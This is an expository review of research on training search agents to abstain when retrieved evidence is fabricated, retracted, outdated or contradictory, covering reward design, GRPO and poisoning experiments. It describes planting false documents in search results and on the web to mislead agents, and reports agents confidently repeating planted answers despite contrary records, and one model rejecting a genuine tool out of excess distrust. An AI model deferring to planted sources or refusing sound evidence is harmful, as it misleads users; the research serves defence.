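# Training language-model agents to abstain when retrieved evidence is fabricated, retracted or contradictory

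## What it means for a search agent to abstain

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It writes a query, reads the text that a search engine or document store returns, and then either writes another query or stops. It can stop by answering or by abstaining, which means stating that the evidence does not support an answer. Abstention matters because search results can be bad, and an agent that must always answer will answer from bad results too. The results may include an invented study, a retracted paper, advice from a decade ago, or two reports that cannot both be right, even when nothing in the question suggests a problem.

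### The loop, and where abstention fits into it

Training studies keep the search loop short. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) allows an agent at most four queries over a fixed copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and each query returns three passages. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's final output as either a valid answer or one extra symbol that stands for abstention. Abstention can therefore be scored during training like any other output.

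Sometimes an agent has grounds to abstain before it searches. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two good answers until the user specifies the country or the US state, and no search will settle which one the user meant. Other grounds appear only in the search results. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use many kinds of tools. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should not. In 166 pairs, the obstacle is visible in the request or the list of tools. In the other 97, it appears only after a tool returns something, such as a file whose metadata give its version as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025. Agents usually can't discover fabricated and retracted sources until this later stage, because the question itself is sound. *AgentAbstain* counts an agent as abstaining only if it ends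 with an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so silently halting halfway does not count.

The harder decision is whether to search again. One useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, since a reworded query may succeed, but a long run of them is a good reason to stop using it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that most of the agents they tested recognised useless results but kept searching anyway. They gave each question a knowledge base of ten paragraphs, made the search tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions, and recorded the agent's verdict on each result and its next move. The agents labelled the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such verdicts in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions, and otherwise mostly kept searching until their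 budget ran out.

An agent can also stop searching without abstaining. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues forced one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to answer after those five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, presumably from memory. Whether a 40% chance of being right justifies an answer depends on the penalty for a wrong one, which is set by the training reward.

Searching more can make an agent less likely to abstain when it should. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. As the search limit for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose step by step to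 19, accuracy levelled off after about seven, while abstention kept falling. The unanswerable questions had no answer whatever the search returned (who won the 2030 World Cup, for example), so the result does not carry over directly to sound questions with bad sources, but it does count against the idea that an agent in doubt can always just search more.

### Five conditions of the evidence

Evidence can fail an agent in at least five ways.

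- It is *missing* when no retrieved document contains what the question needs.
- It is *fabricated* when someone, or some language model, invented the document or the findings in it.
- It is *retracted* when the publication is real but its publisher has formally withdrawn it.
- It is *outdated* when it was sound at the time of writing and later facts have replaced it.
- It is *contradictory* when documents that each look acceptable support answers that cannot all be true.

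An invented example shows how these differ. A user asks whether melvatine, a made-up drug, lowers the risk of a second stroke in adults with diabetes. The first search returns three documents. Document A reports a randomised trial in 3,000 adults with diabetes, in which 12% of the placebo group and 9% of the melvatine group had a second stroke within two years. Document B is a national guideline that recommends melvatine after a stroke but does not mention diabetes. Document C is a hospital leaflet on how to take the tablets. The right answer is yes, and it rests on A alone. A is therefore the primary evidence, meaning the passage that settles the question. The variations that follow change one document at a time.

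| Condition | What changes | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A is now a trial in adults without diabetes | Search again for a trial in people with diabetes; abstain if several differently worded queries find none |
| Fabricated | C is now an invented trial report in which melvatine raises the risk | Discard C and answer yes from A |
| Retracted | The publisher withdraws A after failing to verify its patient records | Search for another trial; if there is none, abstain and mention the retraction |
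| Outdated | A is now the trial's interim report, which the final results have since replaced | Search for the final results and answer from them |
| Contradictory | C is now a second genuine trial of similar size that found no effect | Search for an analysis that pools or explains the two trials; failing that, report the disagreement instead of a yes or no |

Abstaining is not the right first step in any of these rows, and in the fabricated case it would be a mistake. Abstaining when sufficient reliable evidence was available is *false abstention*, and an agent that gives up at the first sign of forgery will do it often. The condition's label alone doesn't determine the right response. If the forger had replaced A instead of C, the agent would have had nothing left to answer from and would have needed another search. If the publisher had withdrawn the leaflet, nothing would have changed.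 If the guideline had recommended melvatine for people with diabetes solely because of A, retracting A would have left that recommendation without support, even though the guideline itself had not been withdrawn.

Yang and colleagues do something similar at scale. They make one known change to their Wikipedia collection for each question, so they know the correct response in advance. If they delete the primary passage, the agent should abstain. If they edit that passage to state a different answer, the agent should give the new answer. If they leave the passage unchanged but add paraphrased copies of a false claim, the agent should still give the original answer.

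For the edited passage, "correct" means correct according to the altered collection, so training rewards the agent for believing a primary passage that the experimenters changed. An agent that sees only the text could not tell this passage from a skilled forgery of document A. It would need outside information, such as a publisher's record.

### Ignorance, distrust and refusal

An agent may withhold an answer for quite different reasons, which ordinary usage does not distinguish. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and groups the reasons for it into three categories: the query (which may be ambiguous or unanswerable by anyone, for example), the model's knowledge, and human values such as safety and privacy. In its formal scheme, a system scores each of the three and abstains completely if any score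 is zero. Distrust of a source has no score of its own. The survey classes conflicting or insufficient context as a defect of the query, which seems odd for a question as clear as the one about melvatine. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, comes a little closer to covering distrust of a source, since it treats outdated information as a separate reason to abstain, alongside false premises and unknown answers.

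Ignorance, distrust of a source and refusal on grounds of harm call for different behavior from a search agent. Not knowing a fact is the normal starting point and a reason to search, so a model that has never come across melvatine should still answer yes if document A is sound. Distrusting a source rules out only that document. The others may or may not be enough to answer the question, and the distrusted claim may still be true. Refusal on grounds of harm doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence, so an agent should decline to say how much melvatine would poison someone without leaving traces, however good the toxicology papers are. Below, "abstaining" does not include such refusals.

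Different kinds of abstention may be less separate inside a model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the part that calls for abstention: a film title with or without the year that identifies it, a real or invented novel, and a harmless or harmful instruction. For each contrast, they averaged the model's internal activations on either side and took the difference, which gives a direction in activation space. Adding that direction while the model ran made it abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. Directions from one contrast also changed behaviour on the other two, which suggests that they share a component. None of the contrasts involved a retrieved document, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstaining because of an unreliable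 source shares this component too. The results still give some reason to check whether training a model for one kind of abstention affects other kinds.

### Training and scoring

Developers train such agents in two ways, often one after the other. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce complete example runs, including the queries, results and final output. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final output. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and scores each attempt against the others. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first train a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 5,000 runs from a larger model, a step often called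 a warm start, and then train it on 5,000 questions with GRPO. The warm start matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows now and then.

To measure the result, evaluators sort the outputs into correct, wrong and abstained. Suppose an agent faces 100 questions, gets 50 right, abstains on 20 and gets 30 wrong. Its *accuracy* is the share of all questions answered correctly, 50/100 or 50%. Its *precision* is the share of its answers that are correct, with abstentions left out: 50/80, or 62.5%. Abstaining can only raise precision if it removes answers that were likelier than average to be wrong, and it never raises accuracy. Zhang, Fan and colleagues therefore combine the two in a reliability-aware F1 score, or *RA-F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy:

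RA-F1 = 2 × 0.625 × 0.50 / (0.625 + 0.50) ≈ 0.556

The formula simplifies to twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of answers given, here 100/180. Its weakness is that one more answer raises the expected score whenever that answer's chance of being right exceeds half the current RA-F1. For this agent that threshold is about 28%, so a guess that is wrong seven times in ten still raises the expected score.

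The loophole was known before the metric had this name. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used the same harmonic mean for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and warned that it can reward guessing. In their results, GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0, although GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 60.8% of the questions and declined 1%, while Claude gave wrong answers to 36.1% and declined 35%. GPT-4o scored higher because it also got more questions right. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. Whoever sets the penalty has to judge how bad errors are. With a penalty of 1, the agent in the example scores 50 − 30 = 20 points, and with a penalty of 9 it scores 50 − 270 = −220.

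Accuracy, precision and RA-F1 do not depend on whether the 20 abstentions were justified. To judge that, the evaluator needs to know which questions had sufficient reliable evidence. Suppose 80 of the 100 did, and the agent abstained on 12 of them. The false-abstention rate, as Wen and colleagues define it, is then 12/80, or 15%. If all 20 abstentions had been on those 80 questions, the rate would be 25%, but the other three metrics would be the same. This is why some evaluations use paired tests, in which the same question appears once with adequate evidence and once without.

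### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that answered from retrieved evidence and could decline to answer. It was built at DeepMind from a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search once and never wrote its own queries, so it was not quite a search agent in the present sense. It generated up to 64 candidate answers from the results, each with a supporting quotation, and a constraint on the output ensured that the quotations were verbatim. A second model, trained on human comparisons of such answers, scored the candidates. The system returned the highest-scoring answer, or "I don't know" if that score fell below a threshold.

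Human raters judged the answers plausible and supported by their quotations 80% of the time on a filtered set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on questions that asked for explanations. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80% for the remaining questions. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions. The abstention came entirely from the score threshold, because the answering model itself had been trained always to answer.

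Raters judged whether GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, which is different from whether they were true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Some false answers came with real quotations. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

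Menick and colleagues acknowledged that this happened because their system treated whatever the search engine returned as reliable. The scoring model received only the question, the answer and the quotation with its page title, so an invented trial report with a clear sentence about melvatine could have scored as well as a genuine one. They wrote that a complete approach would have to account for fallible sources. They doubted that a list of approved sites would be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every claim of interest.

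## How agents without abstention training treat false sources

Researchers test how easily false sources mislead search agents by planting false documents where the agents will come across them. The experiments below used existing models without further training, so they show how agents behave without abstention training, although developers may have already given some of the commercial models a little.

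### One false article among thousands

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) uses four miniature webs full of invented companies, laws and studies, so that models can't answer from memory. GPT-5 wrote the 15,476 articles, spread over 77 websites, 43% of them unreliable by design. Shah and Ozgur dropped every question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

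An agent in this environment can open any article and run searches that each return ten titles with snippets. It has up to 100 rounds, and it is told in its prompt that some articles may be fabricated and that it should compare sources. In the adversarial condition, one false article appears at the top of the agent's first search results, and all the accurate articles remain available. One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law. The penalty is $2.5 million in at least four accurate articles but $8.7 million in the planted one, which cites a review that appears nowhere else.

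Each model attempted every question ten times in each condition.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results reveal nothing about false sources.

The agents hardly reacted to the conflict. GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, opened the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the same wrong figure.

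The questions were answerable. People using the same search tool on 50 questions from one of the four webs scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. That is a small sample, and these people, unlike the agents, were told that the whole world was synthetic. A more serious limit is that all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

### A direct falsehood against evidence in pieces

In the penalty example, the agent can read the right figure directly, but in the 100 tasks of *DRNoise* (2026), no accurate document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To answer it, the agent must match supplier codes to names, check when certificates expire, and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. A separate set of records leads to the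 same supplier. The experimenters then add a single trade-press article that names a different supplier.

They ran five models on both versions and measured *deference*, the share of questions that a model answered correctly on the clean collection but answered with the planted answer when the false document was present.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, false document added | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
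| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B's score fell the least only because it was low to begin with. In one run of 100 tasks with the false document, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 12 times, the planted answer 87 times and something else once, so it abstained at most once. The records were enough to answer every question, so abstaining would not have been ideal, but it would have been better than 87 confident errors.

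Further tests on GPT-5.4 help explain this. With the false document present, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the experimenters gave it all the records along with the false document, so it didn't need to search, it got 91 of 100 right. The directness of the false claim also mattered. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the true answer outright cut deference from 84.0% to 35.8%. When the false claim came from an anonymous forum post instead of a trade publication, deference fell to 54.3%, but presenting it as an official audit made almost no difference.

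A general instruction to verify the answer raised accuracy with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific instruction, that summaries might be wrong and records should take precedence, raised it to 67. Because the second instruction more or less describes how the false document misleads the model, the result is better evidence that GPT-5.4 can use the records than that such an instruction would protect against other kinds of false document.

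### Planted web content and newer models

People already plant false content on the live web. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and published fake reviews of it. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

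The outcome depends largely on whether the agent finds the planted page. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, a company blog post that also promotes Salesforce's own defences, reports tests of two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 difficult questions. When the experimenters inserted a false document directly into the search results, about 80% of the agents' answers matched the planted one exactly. Which of the first five searches contained the document made little difference. When they instead placed one false document per question in a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, the larger model still gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell by less, from 21.9% to 9.0%, so some of the planted answers must have replaced other wrong answers. Both models also searched less and reported higher confidence after encountering planted content.

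Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found much larger differences between models. They mixed planted pages into real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often the agent recommended the product or service that the pages promoted. Across all types of planted content, the rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The number of distinct sources repeating the claim had a large effect, but the position of a planted page had little, although Shah and Ozgur had suspected that agents give too much weight to whatever ranks first.

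A rate of zero doesn't prove good judgement, though, because an agent that distrusts everything unfamiliar will do very well on a test made up only of false claims. In a side experiment on add-on skills for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine open-source agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases that contained no planted content. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, accepting invented skills in 17 of 18 cases.

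Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest in these experiments. The agents answered 120 shopping questions using a collection of 72,039 real pages, to which the researchers added false pages about invented brands. The false pages came in three versions, from bare assertions to pages with ratings, certificates and apparent supporting reports. The rates below cover only runs in which the agent saw an invented brand, and they count even weak endorsements such as "worth considering".

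| Model and prompt | Bare assertion | Apparent supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, ordinary prompt | 29.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt with a warning | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary prompt | 33.3% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt with a warning | 33.3% | 42.9% |

So newer, larger models can have the basic weakness too. The evidence on confidence comes from older models (the OpenAI models in Synthetic Web and the two gpt-oss models) and may not hold for newer ones.

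The rate at which a given model falls for false sources also varies between tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash endorsed the planted product in 20.1% of Chen and colleagues' cases and in 36–44% of Bi and colleagues' cases with the ordinary prompt, while its deference rate on DRNoise was 98.1%. Some of the gap is due to differences between the three measures. Another likely reason is that the genuine pages in the two shopping-style tests name real products, while on DRNoise only the false document contains a ready-made answer.

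### Not noticing, answering anyway and stopping too soon

Quite different failures can lead an agent to give a planted answer in its final output, and a training method that fixes one may not fix the others.

The agent may not notice that anything is wrong. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) showed 19 models one untrustworthy document at a time, in 60 invented scenarios, and asked whether it belonged in a summary for the user. The models passed it on in 62–98% of cases. They couldn't search, so they had little to go on besides the text. GPT-4.1 passed on fewer documents when given extra information, going from 90.0% unaided to 45.0% with a fact-check, 25.0% with a warning about the source, and 6.7% with both. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier.

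Sometimes the signs are in plain view. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search tool with a model that writes documents to order, and tested small GPT-5 variants and open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several of the open models answered confidently from pages with obvious marks of an unreliable site. In that condition, however, the experimenters kept the facts on the pages correct, so the result shows indifference to the source and not belief in a falsehood. Newer models miss signs too. Bi and colleagues had a language model score how well each agent recognised bad evidence, from 0 to 2. With the ordinary prompt, the average over ten agents was 1.02 for bare assertions and only 0.33 for pages with apparent support. (A retraction can be harder still to spot, since an old copy of the paper may carry no sign of it.)

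An agent may also *notice the problem and answer anyway*. The clearest examples come from Salesforce's tests, where the agents searched for support for the planted answer, often found none, and still reported it confidently. One GPT-5.4 run on DRNoise looks similar. By its seventh search, the agent had retrieved records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. The late delivery came up again in the ninth search, but the agent still answered Rook Machining, the planted name. This is slightly weaker evidence, because the run shows what the agent had retrieved but not whether it detected the contradiction.

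Agents may ignore the result of a check less often than they fail to check at all. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that wasn't planted. Agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they saw a planted brand with the ordinary prompt, and in about 17% with the warning. Of the 23 warned agents that first accepted a false brand and then made such a check, 17 dropped the brand. The sample is small, but it suggests that getting agents to check would help more than getting them to believe the result.

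The third failure is *stopping too soon*. In another DRNoise task, GPT-5.4 searched twice and got the same five documents both times. The records among them neither established the right answer, Blue Heron, nor ruled out the planted one, Silver Larch, but GPT-5.4 answered Silver Larch. Without the false document, it had searched four times and answered correctly.

DRNoise includes a formula that separates this failure from the previous one. Let *r* be the probability that the agent retrieves evidence against the planted answer before it stops. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the planted answer if it has not retrieved such evidence, and δ₁ the probability that it does so if it has. Then:

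P(planted answer) = (1 − *r*)δ₀ + *r*δ₁

Stopping early lowers *r*, and disregarding a refutation raises δ₁. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes three more searches, all of which would succeed, and that the agent has a 20% chance of stopping with the planted answer before each one. It completes all three with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so it gives the planted answer 48.8% of the time even if it never disregards a refutation (δ₁ = 0). Raising the search limit would not help, because the agent stops by choice. Abstention training could help by lowering δ₀, since an agent that stops early can still report that it hasn't established the answer.

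Most of GPT-5.4's failures seem to come from its search. In the run described above, it switched from a right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks, and had retrieved a complete set of records on only 10 of them. When it was given all the records, it got 91 of 100 tasks right, so it could solve at least 59 of those 68 with complete records. The comparison is imperfect because providing the records also removes the need to search, and because a partial set can be enough to refute a false claim.

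More searching does not fix the problem by itself. Shah and Ozgur describe a GPT-5 run that made 162 tool calls to put a series of regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong. They also describe a false abstention by an o1 agent, which made ten tool calls on a question about computing prices and then reported that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained what it needed.

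## Rewards that remove abstention and rewards that restore it

An agent that stops searching too early can still abstain, but the usual training reward gives it no incentive to. Most search agents learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. If an agent's best guess has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is *p* for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0, even if it is only 2%.

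### How right-or-wrong scoring removes abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state the argument in general form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a grader binary if every response scores 0 or 1 and every version of "I don't know" scores 0. Abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are right. They call the proof trivial and are more concerned with how common such graders are. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used binary grading. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

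A training reward acts on a model directly, whereas benchmarks influence it only through developers who want a high score. Suppose an agent is trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. It makes six attempts at a question, of which one is right, two are abstentions and three are wrong. The average reward is 1/6. The abstentions and the wrong answers are below that average by the same amount, so training makes both less likely. If no attempt is right, all six earn 0 and the agent learns nothing from the question, so this reward never makes abstention more likely.

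Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect outside search, mainly on mathematics. After standard reinforcement learning, their models mostly declined fewer than 10% of unanswerable questions, and in some cases only about 1%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with synthetic unanswerable ones largely reversed this. On a separate set of unanswerable problems written by people, the rate for the open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1% to 81%. Accuracy on answerable problems generally fell modestly.

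The clearest measurement for search agents comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained the same Qwen model with the recipe of Search-R1, a published search agent. The recipe gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Their prompt explicitly allowed abstaining. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of questions whose primary evidence they had deleted from the collection. Within 100 training steps, that share fell to 3–14% across three runs.

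However, much of the abstention that training removed had been indiscriminate. Every model tested abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it in place, so the untrained model must have abstained on roughly 40% of the questions that the collection could answer. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, because a weak searcher often fails to find evidence that exists. But exact-match training mostly taught the model to answer whether or not the evidence was there, rather than to tell the two situations apart.

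The loss of abstention also seems to depend on whether the training prompt gave the model the option to abstain. Search-R1's prompt doesn't mention it. When Yang and colleagues gave the released Search-R1 model a prompt that did, it abstained on 36.6% of the deleted-evidence questions and 30.2% of the intact ones. But when they trained a model with exact-match rewards on their own questions, with the option in the prompt throughout, it abstained on only 1.4% of the deleted-evidence questions. This is probably because a reward can only suppress behaviour that occurs during training. If so, some agents may still have a tendency to abstain that their usual prompt doesn't bring out.

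### A price for wrong answers

If a wrong answer costs λ points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, then answering has an expected reward of

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ.

The expected reward for answering is above zero only when *p* exceeds the *abstention threshold*, λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is about 9% with λ = 0.1, 50% with λ = 1, and 90% with λ = 9. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and a threshold of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 40% of the time when forced to answer after five useless searches, so it should answer if the penalty λ is below 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and abstain if it is higher.

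Kalai and colleagues use the same formula to choose a penalty for a given confidence threshold. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the grader should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. (For *t* = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, as some examinations for people do. If the threshold is hidden, no single model is best, because a model that abstains often will score lower than one that rarely abstains when the penalty is light, and higher when it is heavy. Training with one fixed penalty has a similar drawback, because the agent learns the same threshold for every user. A 9% threshold might be acceptable for a pub quiz, but it would be reckless for a question about stroke medication.

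Rewarding the agent for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing it for errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *r*, the agent should answer when *p*, the probability that its answer is right, is greater than *r*. A reward of 0.2 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 0.25 for a wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues set λ at 0.1 but add two rules that make the agent more cautious than a 9% threshold suggests. A correct answer earns only 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the primary passage, which raises the threshold to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%. And on questions whose evidence they deleted, abstaining earns a full point. An agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that the evidence is gone can expect 0.3 from abstaining. If a correct answer would earn the full point, the agent should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds (0.1 +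 0.3)/1.1, or about 36%. So even a small penalty can encourage considerable caution if the training questions include some on which abstaining is correct.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

GRPO doesn't use the reward as it stands. For each question, the standard version subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Yang and colleagues show that the division can remove λ altogether. Take six attempts at one question, of which two abstain and four are wrong:

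| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | −0.1 | −1 |
| Group average | −0.067 | −0.667 |
| Standard deviation | 0.047 | 0.471 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Making the penalty λ ten times larger makes both the distance from the average and the standard deviation ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same. If *k* of *G* attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). Neither advantage depends on λ, so any positive penalty pushes the agent towards abstaining equally strongly.

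The penalty does not cancel in groups that contain a right answer, but those groups can't make up for the distortion. Consider a second group with λ = 0.1, in which one attempt is right, two abstain and three are wrong. The average reward is 0.117, so each abstention falls 0.117 short. Across both groups, the agent answered eight times and was right once, or 12.5% of the time. This is above the 9% threshold, so the agent ought to learn to answer. It does if training only subtracts the average, because an abstention then gains 0.067 in the failed group and loses 0.117 in the other. If training also divides by the standard deviation, an abstention gains 1.41 in the failed group and loses only 0.29 in the other, so the agent learns to abstain.

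In practice, too, agents trained with the division and λ = 0.1 abstained on 61–79% of *answerable* questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the subtraction and drop the division. With that change, in runs without a warm start, abstention on deleted-evidence questions rose gradually as λ increased, from 31.3% at λ = 0 to 40.6% at 0.05, 42.2% at 0.1 and 44.9% at 0.2, while accuracy on the unaltered collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. Agents still abstained at λ = 0 because the reward gave a full point for abstaining when the evidence was gone. Yang and colleagues point out that the threshold describes what would maximize reward and doesn't guarantee that a trained agent can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

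### AWA-RL's reward for abstaining

Zhang, Fan and colleagues start from the idea that one fixed reward for abstaining can't suit both easy and hard questions. Their method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), sets a separate abstention reward for each training question. A right answer receives 1 and a wrong answer receives 0.

They begin with a version of the agent that has had no abstention training, and estimate the probability *p* that it answers each question correctly. If *p* is below 0.05, they raise it to 0.05. They then raise *p* to the power γ, a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. An exponent below 1 makes a fraction larger, so the agent's record looks better than it was: with γ = 0.2, a success rate of 40% becomes 0.4^0.2, or about 83%. The reason for this flattery is that abstaining takes much less work than a search with several steps, and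 agents drift towards it if it pays well. The base reward for abstaining is

1 − *p*^γ,

which for this question is 0.17. With γ = 1 it would be 0.60.

Answering a question with success rate *p* earns *p* on average, so answering and abstaining break even where *p* = 1 − *p*^γ. For γ = 1, that is 0.5. For γ = 0.2, it is about 0.245, since 0.245^0.2 ≈ 0.755. On a question that the agent gets right 40% of the time, answering therefore has the higher expected reward at γ = 0.2, and abstaining does at γ = 1. Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead treat *p*^γ as the expected reward for answering, although an agent earns 1 only when it is right, which happens with probability *p*. Their account implies that an agent with γ = 0.2 should never abstain, because even at the minimum *p* of 0.05, *p*^γ is 0.55, which is more than the 0.45 for abstaining. In their experiments, the agent abstained on 19–25%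 of questions.

The last step adjusts the reward for abstaining to the agent's behaviour during training. The expected abstention rate is the average of 1 − *p*^γ over a batch of questions. The reward falls when the agent abstains more than expected and rises when it abstains less. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the base reward is 0.17. If the agent abstains on 60% of attempts, it is halfway between the expected rate and 100%, so the reward moves halfway from 0.17 towards −1, to about −0.42, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If the agent abstains on only 10%, the reward moves halfway towards +1, to about 0.58. Zhang, Fan and colleagues smooth the measured rate over successive steps and change the reward only in jumps, so that the agent isn't trained on a reward that shifts with noise.

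AWA-RL keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so Yang and colleagues' result applies to it too. In a group of abstentions and wrong answers, abstention rewards of 0.05 and 0.58 have the same effect, because only the sign of the reward matters. The batch correction can push this reward below zero, and such groups then discourage abstaining. This is probably a large part of why the method is stable.

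### What AWA-RL's experiments found

Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and tested it on questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require several facts to answer. They compared AWA-RL with simpler ways of encouraging abstention, with and without a warm start.

The first experiments changed the training data and left the reward alone. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples in supervised training ended in abstention, the agent abstained on 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of test questions. Adding more of these examples didn't consistently increase abstention, although precision rose from 53.0% to between 57.0% and 59.5%. Mixing unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning had erratic effects. Without a warm start, shares of 10%, 20% and 30% led to abstention rates of 6.0%, 29.3% and 52.2%, and at the highest share, accuracy dropped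 from 47.2% to 30.5%. With a warm start, the same shares led to rates of 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%.

The test can't establish that the warm-started agents are stubbornly overconfident, as Zhang, Fan and colleagues call them, because the questions in all three datasets have answers. Even an agent that had learned to recognise unanswerable questions perfectly would rarely abstain on these datasets. Song, Shi and Zhao, who found that a 10% share worked well, tested their models on unanswerable problems.

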